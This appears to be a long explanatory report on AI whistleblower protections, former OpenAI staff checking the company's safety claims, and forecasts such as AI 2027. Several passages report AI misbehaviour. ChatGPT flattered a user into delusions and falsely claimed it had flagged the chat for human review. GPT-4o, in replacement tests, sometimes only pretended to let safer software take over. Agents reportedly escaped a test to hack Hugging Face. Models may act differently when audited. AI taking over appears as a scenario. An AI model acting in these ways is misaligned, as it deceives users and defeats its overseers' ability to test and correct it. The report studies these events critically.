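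Similarly, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025. SB 315, the frontier AI law that the state passed in July 2026, is best known for requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Audits could make the public less dependent on employees coming forward, though an auditor may miss something the staff all know.

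### The federal bill and the groups behind it

State-by-state protection is a poor fit for companies with offices in several states. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees at AI companies who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes over this protection into private arbitration.

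In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress does not appear to have passed the amendment by early December 2026.

In December 2025 three former OpenAI employees, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Todor Markov, signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to the leaders of Congress from the National Whistleblower Center and other groups. They wanted the federal bill passed, but not as part of a deal in which Congress would override the states' AI laws. They argued that whistleblower protections often depend on other laws. If no law requires a company to publish accurate safety information, an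 employee who knows the information is false has no violation to report.

The federal bill would partly avoid this problem, because it covers dangers as well as violations. But an official who receives a report also needs some power to act on it, which the state laws provide. Nine days after the letter, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, though the order can't repeal SB 53 by itself.

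The letter's signatories include several of the organisations that an employee might turn to for help:

- The Signals Network supports whistleblowers in high-profile technology cases.
- The Government Accountability Project represents whistleblowers across government and industry.
- Psst.org gives workers a secure place to store information while they decide what to do with it.
- Whistleblower Partners is a law firm.

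Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which specialises in frontier labs. Koch and Amber Scorah, a co-founder of Psst.org, also write with former lab staff. With Alex Turner, they argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to.

These groups have an interest in more whistleblowing, but the worked example shows why someone would need them. Whether it is safe or ruinous to disclose something can depend on who is told, and few researchers know whom they can safely tell. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to advocacy groups either. Talking confidentially to a lawyer first is normally much safer.

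The table compares the measures. Each of them also protects at least some reports of violations of law.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What danger they may report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version | Employees and contractors, with a separate clause for outside assessors | A catastrophic risk to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Later amendments replaced it |
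| California SB 53 as enacted | Employees responsible for certain safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | A substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety | In force |
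| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Proposed |

### Leaks, duplication and vague thresholds

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that the labs' main fear was losing proprietary information. He accepted part of their case, saying that if too many people qualified for the protections, more might use them "in an unfair way to the companies".

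Fear of leaks is reasonable when a model's design can be worth billions of dollars, but it is a poor argument for the cuts that legislators made. SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. A contractor's report to the attorney general would be held under the same secrecy as a safety researcher's. Covering more people does create more chances for error and malice, and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature or other agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets. But tighter rules for handling reports would address leaks more directly than excluding the people who see the risks.

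Federal trade-secret law already makes a similar compromise. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower law, it does not protect people who report conduct that is dangerous but legal.

A second objection is that California already had enough whistleblower law. LawAI partly agrees. Section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports a violation, so a special AI law would probably be redundant unless it added something, such as protection for reporting dangers that are still legal. SB 53 adds this, but only for covered employees. The duplication argument is therefore better as an argument for New York's approach, in which one general rule covers dangers in every industry without having to define a frontier developer.

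The complaint that the thresholds are vague comes from supporters of whistleblowers. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk might cause. This overstates the test, since the law requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts have not made people wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

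That is a good defence of the federal bill but a much weaker one of SB 53. In California the danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and the federal cases don't help an employee judge whether a flaw could do that much harm. An OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's agents might escape a test and break into Hugging Face would have been worried about an autonomous cyberattack, which is a type of event the law covers. But the employee would also have needed reason to expect harm on that scale, and a cautious person might well have kept quiet. Under the federal bill, a substantial and specific danger to the public would have been enough.

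### Whether anyone has used the protections

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual report on employees' disclosures, in anonymous and aggregated form. No official figures are available yet, so outsiders can't tell how many disclosures the office has received, if any.

If a whistleblower's report under SB 53 has made a difference anywhere, it was most likely in Rob Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, but the public evidence doesn't show that one did. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, summarizes the case without mentioning a disclosure under SB 53. A confidential report could have prompted Bonta's investigation without anyone outside the office knowing.

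In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal to report possible violations of state or federal law, including data-security and hacking laws. Workers can stay anonymous. Her alert named no company or investigation, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

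Some recent disputes show that a real case can easily fall outside SB 53's protection. In January 2026, the month the law took effect, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Even if she is right, harm to children from a chatbot's conversations would not normally count as a catastrophic risk, so she would probably have to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

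The closest thing to a court test is a suit that Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the chatbot Grok, filed against xAI in Santa Clara County in June 2026. Kim alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that his warnings included the risk that Grok would spread information about weapons. No court appears to have ruled on his claims.

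Kim lost his job more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he will presumably have to rely on older law. SB 53 might not have helped him anyway. His last role was leading the development of research tools, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Although he argued for safety inside the company, xAI could reply that it had never made him responsible for it.

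## Former staff checking their old employers' safety claims

Former employees who check safety claims using only public documents disclose no secrets, so they don't need a whistleblower law. Steven Adler and Miles Brundage, who both left OpenAI in late 2024, have done much of the best-documented work of this kind. Adler spent four years there, leading product safety in 2021 and later running tests for dangerous capabilities. Brundage, the former senior adviser on AGI readiness, now argues that independent auditors should check the companies' claims, with access to information the companies keep private.

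### How a check works

A check has five steps:

1. Find a public commitment precise enough for the company to break. The usual places are safety frameworks, system cards and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.
2. Find what the company published or did.
3. Compare the two, making sure both concern the same version of the same model.
4. Ask the company to explain any gap.
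5. Publish the evidence, so that others can repeat the comparison.

Any patient reader can do most of this checking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared OpenAI's March 2026 release of GPT-5.4 Pro with the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The card covered only the Thinking version, and the writers found no public safety tests of Pro. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately, so the post's title overstated the evidence. After a reader objected, the writers conceded that "model" was probably the wrong word for Pro and changed it to "system". The difference may matter legally, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

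Inside experience helps most with the third step. Someone who has run safety tests knows which ones are feasible, and can notice when a system card describes one test in a way that makes readers think a different one was run.

### Missing tests and missing reports

OpenAI promised in its 2023 safety framework to test fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training on a narrow set of examples. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen may still contain the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning can bring it out. Testers who try only the ordinary version can therefore underestimate what a thief or a determined misuser could get from the model.

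In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had kept this promise only in a limited way. OpenAI's report on a newer model, o3-mini, described how a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o had performed on a biological task, but gave no such result for o3-mini. Adler told the newspaper that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping its promise. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that it was confident in its methods.

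Days later OpenAI published a revised framework. By Adler's reading, it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models in general, and OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. He criticized OpenAI for not being clear that it was scaling back its commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and said it was better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it.

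In August 2025 OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the result still fell short of its "High" risk threshold. Outside reviewers included METR, an evaluation group founded by former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, and OpenAI published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had and had not adopted. This was close to what Adler had asked for, but OpenAI also had its own reason to run the tests, since anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it.

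Adler also criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. He told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency, but that each company could decide whether and when to publish one. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need its own card because it was not a frontier model. In February OpenAI had released its deep research tool about three weeks before the tool's system card, a long delay if the card is supposed to help people decide whether a product is safe to use. In May it opened a public page of safety test scores that included GPT-4.1. The page provided some of the missing information, but much less explanation than a system card.

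### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 1 May Fortune (2025) quoted Adler comparing this behaviour with the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It was less clear how OpenAI had missed the problem.

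The next day, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI conceded that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it, a decision it now called "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

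This was a real correction, but Adler did not cause it, since OpenAI had withdrawn the update before he commented. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May, he wrote that OpenAI should have had a test for sycophancy, but wondered what it would have shown. By OpenAI's own account, its testers had warned the company and it released the update anyway, so a test would have helped only if managers were willing to act on the result.

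### A million words with Allan Brooks

Adler's most detailed analysis concerns a single user. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in 2025. It persuaded him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. With Brooks's permission, Adler read the whole conversation, more than a million words, and published his findings in October.

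Adler measured the flattery with classifiers, programs that label each message for particular qualities. OpenAI had developed them for research with MIT and made them public. TechCrunch reported that Adler ran them on a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness", according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

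These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison group. ChatGPT also agrees with people who make harmless requests, so Adler would have needed to run the same classifiers on ordinary conversations to show how unusual this one was. One extreme case also can't show how common such conversations are. The results do support the narrower claim that OpenAI had tools that could have flagged this conversation. Adler also said that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That seems likely given how long the conversation went on, but OpenAI has not said whether it was running the classifiers on live conversations.

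The transcript was better evidence than the percentages. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he demanded that it report itself. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later told him that it had submitted several critical flags for human review. Both statements were false. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that ChatGPT's claims were so insistent that Adler began to wonder whether OpenAI had added the feature after he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it hadn't.

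Adler's first-hand knowledge of these systems was nearly a year old, so he was right not to rely on it. If he had skipped the fourth step, he could have published a guess.

Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm in detail. They sent generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and, according to Adler, did not escalate the case to the team responsible for safety.

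OpenAI did not dispute the findings in its reply to Nolan. It said the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions. Adler's recommendations overlapped with these changes. He wanted OpenAI to nudge users into fresh chats, use its classifiers, staff its support teams properly and make ChatGPT honest about its own features. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* presents this advice alongside OpenAI's other changes, such as sending sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5. OpenAI had begun some of the changes before Adler published, so it is hard to credit any of them to him.

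### Asking OpenAI to prove its mental-health claims

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon allow adult content in ChatGPT. Adler responded in a *New York Times* essay on 28 October. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* quotes his central demand, that people "deserve more than just a company's word" and that OpenAI should "Prove it."

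OpenAI had published figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) the day before the essay appeared. The table gives the main ones. "Undesired" responses fell short of OpenAI's own guidelines.

| Type of conversation | Weekly users showing signs | Drop in undesired responses in live use, new GPT-5 against August's version | Drop in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, new GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Automated test score, previous GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
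|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its system flags some harmless ones. Adler called the release a "great first step" but objected that it gave no comparison with earlier months. The figures showed that ChatGPT was giving better answers to people in distress, but without that comparison nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the number of users in crisis was rising or falling.

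The automated scores also exaggerate the progress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company designed the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so an older model will score poorly on them. The clinicians' ratings are more convincing, though they too concerned deliberately difficult conversations, and clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI's headline figure was the 65 to 80% drop measured in live use, which only OpenAI can check.

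Georgetown Law made a related criticism, that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or promised regular updates. OpenAI had warned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm cases. If this means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, it started at no more than 67%. Yet the previous October, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations on the same subject. The later tests were presumably harder, but OpenAI didn't give the starting rate or explain how the two sets of tests compared. It also gave no new figures for how many users showed signs of crisis. By then OpenAI had published a fair amount of evidence about its models'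 answers, but not the trend that Adler had asked for.

### Brundage and the history of GPT-2

Brundage's best-known check was of OpenAI's account of how it had handled GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In a March 2025 document on its approach to safety, the company described this as an example of "outsized caution" and connected it with an older view that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI said it now expected gradual progress and preferred to release systems step by step and learn from their use.

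Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused OpenAI on X of rewriting history. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with the gradual approach OpenAI was now presenting as new, and that none of it depended on expecting a sudden jump.

The public record mostly supports him. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. It released the model gradually, with a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, and it published what it learned along the way.

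It is less clear whether the caution was excessive. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Brundage, defending a decision he had helped make, conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but argued that this didn't make it responsible given what OpenAI knew in early 2019.

Brundage cared about the episode because he feared that OpenAI was setting a standard under which it would keep releasing new models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The company would also have less reason to be cautious again if it saw its past caution as a mistake.

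### The case for independent auditing

Former employees can compare documents, but they can't make a company produce its raw data. Brundage proposes audits as a solution. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on audit standards. It argues that AI companies should not be left to assess their own systems, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it aims to make third-party audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

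He and more than 30 co-authors set out the plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same day. The paper defines an audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole organisation, including the models it uses internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. OpenAI's sycophancy problem shows the value of this wide scope, because an auditor who tested only the model would not have learned that managers had overruled their own testers.

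The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, auditors get more access and their findings deserve more confidence. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* explains that Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", strong enough for countries to rely on when checking each other's promises. The co-authors recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

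An auditor with Level 1 access could rerun some tests on a finished model, but probably could not confirm OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Confirming it would require a sample of real conversations and the method for classifying them.

Even an auditor with good access can be fooled. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) called this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. A company could prepare a special version of a model for its auditors, or a model could behave differently when it detects a test. Auditors can reduce the first risk by inspecting the systems that customers use, but the second may remain even if the company is honest.

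Auditors also need funding, and those who depend on the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described these employees as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and took their support as a sign that insiders want more accountability. But the donations also show how hard it is to find people who understand the labs and have no ties to them. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, could gain commercially if audits became standard. These donors' interests don't make auditing a bad idea, and former employees have proposed several other policies as well.

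### What former staff cannot check

Inside knowledge quickly goes out of date. GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* reports that Adler based his objection to adult content partly on his team's 2021 finding that many GPT-3 users were steering the model into sexual fantasies. That experience gave him good reason to expect trouble, but it predates ChatGPT and can't show how well OpenAI's current safeguards work.

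An outsider's test results can go out of date even faster, so a finding that was correct when tested can be wrong by the time people read it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to compare the chat apps people use with the programming interface researchers usually test. Behaviour through the same interface reversed completely within two months.

Confidentiality can also keep former staff from quoting their best evidence. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), Adler said that no frontier lab believed it could stop the Chinese government from stealing its models. His evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had never claimed they could. That inference is weak on its own, since companies may stay silent for many reasons. Adler may have had better evidence from his time at OpenAI, but he could not have quoted it.

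Critics also choose what to check and how. Most of the well-documented checks by former staff concern OpenAI, which may reflect its large number of outspoken former employees and ChatGPT's popularity. Test design also affects the results. In June 2025, Adler ran role-play tests in which GPT-4o had to choose between letting safer software replace it and only pretending to do so. It chose to stay as much as 72% of the time in some versions of the scenario, but only 18% in others. According to iAfrica, Adler acknowledged that the framing made a significant difference. Quoting only the higher figure would therefore be misleading.

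The companies are selective as well. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's warning that they are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Because they hold the full data, they also have far more to select from than their critics do.

Lawsuits may reveal some of that data. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says a court has coordinated several of the mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, where the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal records that Adler could only ask about. But records show only what a company noticed, so some failures may not be recorded anywhere if Daniel Kokotajlo was right when he told New York's council that labs are poor at detecting misaligned AI.

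## Scenario forecasts and strategy essays, and how they have held up

Three forecasts by former lab employees have drawn the most attention. Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him from its superalignment team. Kokotajlo then led the group that wrote "AI 2027", published in April 2025, a year after he left OpenAI.

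Aschenbrenner's work is a strategy essay, which extrapolates several trends and argues for a response to them. Kokotajlo's two works are scenario forecasts, which narrate how AI may develop and give dates for the events. Both men came to expect that AI would take over AI research in about 2027. It is too early to judge that prediction, but many of their smaller ones can already be checked.

### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

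In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described 2022 in detail, then described 2023 as if all of that had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He pointed out that most storytellers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas working forwards made him keep asking what would really happen next. He admitted that at several points he wrote something implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

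Fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, he predicted that companies would turn large language models into chatbots that were fun but erratic, and that the excitement would become "insane" in 2023. He thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer before answering. He also expected them to build "bureaucracies", now called agent frameworks, in which several copies of a model divide up a task and check each other's work.

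*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, grades every prediction that Kokotajlo's story made for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 of the 35 were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The reader spent only about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who later wrote "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo. Even so, the record is good for a story that Kokotajlo never offered as a list of firm predictions.

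In a later note, Kokotajlo explained that *What 2026 looks like* stops at 2026 because he found 2027 difficult and confusing to write. In his unfinished draft for that year, AI took over. He thought that readers who expected AGI to take 20 years or more had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading.

### Aschenbrenner's arithmetic

Aschenbrenner counted in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of about 3.2. He estimated that two things were each growing by roughly half an order of magnitude a year:

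- the computing power that labs use for their largest training runs, which at that rate grows 100-fold in four years
- the efficiency of training algorithms, so that after four years a lab needs only a hundredth of the computing power to get the same result

The gains multiply because a lab can run better algorithms on more hardware. A hundredfold gain in each would produce a 10,000-fold increase in what Aschenbrenner called effective compute. His own range for the four years after GPT-4 was 1,000-fold to a million-fold.

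He treated "unhobbling" as a separate, third source of progress. The term means changes that help a model use its existing abilities better, such as letting it reason step by step, use a computer, or spend days on a problem. He expected this to turn chatbots into something more like remote colleagues.

Up to this point, the argument is ordinary extrapolation from trends that readers can check. The step from compute to ability is an assumption. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever high-school student. He argued that another jump of similar size would produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher. But the scaling laws that researchers have measured relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, not to its ability to do a particular job. Nobody has shown that the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student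 equals the gap between a high-school student and an AI researcher.

The connection between larger training runs and better models now looks looser than Aschenbrenner implied. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's group guessed, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet completed a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Models improved a great deal in that time. If the guess is right, much of the improvement came from better training methods and from unhobbling, and Aschenbrenner may have been more right about how capable models would become than about how they would get there.

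He also assumed that once AI can do AI research, a lab could run the equivalent of a hundred million researchers, who he thought could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is another 100,000-fold gain. That gain requires extra researchers to remain useful even though their experiments compete for a limited supply of chips.

### How "AI 2027" gets its dates

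*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research. OpenBrain's AI can do all of the company's coding by March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead and loses control of its AI, which kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

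The first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Forecasters at the nonprofit, which Kokotajlo founded to do this work, used two methods to estimate when the milestone would be reached.

The first method extends a trend in "time horizons". METR, the evaluation group, gives models coding tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* acknowledges that people have accused the forecasters of relying too much on straight lines, but argues that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

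The forecasters also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A simplified example shows how much this matters. In March 2025 the best model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, and horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, that is 13 doublings away. At a steady four months each, the doublings take 52 months, and the superhuman coder arrives in July 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, they take about 30 months, and it arrives in September 2027. The real model used a range for every input and ran many simulations.

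The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR had compared models with human experts. The forecasters estimated when models would match the best humans on it, then added time for each gap between the benchmark and the real job, such as larger codebases, vaguer feedback and the need to be cheap as well as good. The added time addresses the objection that tests are easier than real work, but the sizes of the gaps were mostly educated guesses.

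The last input is a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. If the next milestone would take human researchers four years on their own, AI that makes research ten times as fast cuts that to less than five months. The resulting AI is better at research, which raises the multiplier for the following milestone. This is how the scenario gets from a superhuman coder to superintelligence within 2027. In the scenario, the multiplier is only 1.9 at the end of 2026, so nearly all the acceleration happens after that and can't be checked yet.

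### What dates the authors believed, and how they changed them

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. AGI could arrive decades from now but can't arrive in the past, so the distribution has a long tail of later dates.

Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) correctly objected that they had exaggerated the change by comparing an old mode with a new median. But if the project didn't want readers to remember 2027, it probably shouldn't have put the year in the scenario's title.

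The table gives the medians for AGI, here meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland first delayed his forecast after corrections to the model and a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. In April 2026 both forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited faster growth in time horizons, how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was, and the rapid spread of coding agents.

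A much larger change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of "AI 2027". All of them now expected an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65%.

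Kokotajlo and Lifland published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. In 19 months, they pushed their forecast dates back by several years and then brought them forward by more. They deserve credit for changing their minds in public and keeping a record of it. But a median forecast that can move this far after one report is a poor basis for any plan that works only if AGI arrives in a particular year.

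### Criticism of the timeline model

In June 2025, a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published the most detailed technical criticism, which mainly targeted the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the simplified example above, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

This makes the starting point almost irrelevant. If models in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the superhuman coder would arrive about two years later on a steady trend, but only about five months later on the accelerating curve. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on the shape of the curve, and titotal argued that the forecasters had little evidence for that shape. titotal also pointed out that a graph they had circulated showed a different curve from the ones in their model.

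Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them. They did not accept titotal's main conclusion, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They defend the curve by arguing that the trend has to bend upwards at some point, because people can work on projects of almost any length, and an AI that matches people at every length must have an effectively unlimited horizon.

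That is a good argument that the curve will bend eventually, but it doesn't do much to establish when, and the forecast date depends on that. In August 2026 the forecasters conceded much of this. They wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and they began to give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. A superhuman coder in 2027 now looks quite plausible, but titotal was still right about the model.

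### Whether AI is a normal technology

In the same month that "AI 2027" appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected its whole forecast in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think a new method has little effect until people build useful products from it and organisations change how they work. Hospitals and banks change slowly because their mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks. A model can pass the bar exam and still be unable to do a lawyer's job, because exams cover the parts of the job that are easy to test.

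Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", and several colleagues answered that doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. They also pointed out that the scenario requires fast adoption only at AI labs, not at hospitals, and that lab staff are enthusiasts who can use a new model before anyone else.

This seems right about adoption, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fits with labs being the exception. But it doesn't refute the point about tests, because much of research may also be hard to test. In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint article and agreed on more than the titles of their work suggest. They accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until something like AGI exists, and that AGI would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagree, mostly about whether it will come soon.

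### Doubts about the November revision

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thought people were concluding too much from METR's findings, which an earlier explainer by Tadepalli had largely confirmed. METR studied how far AI has automated AI research at one company. People with short and long timelines disagree most about a separate question, whether automated researchers could then build an AI that beats top experts in every other field. Progress in those fields may depend on data that labs can't generate themselves. Tadepalli also suspected that some of Anthropic's speed came from having more chips to run experiments on. If so, METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is too high.

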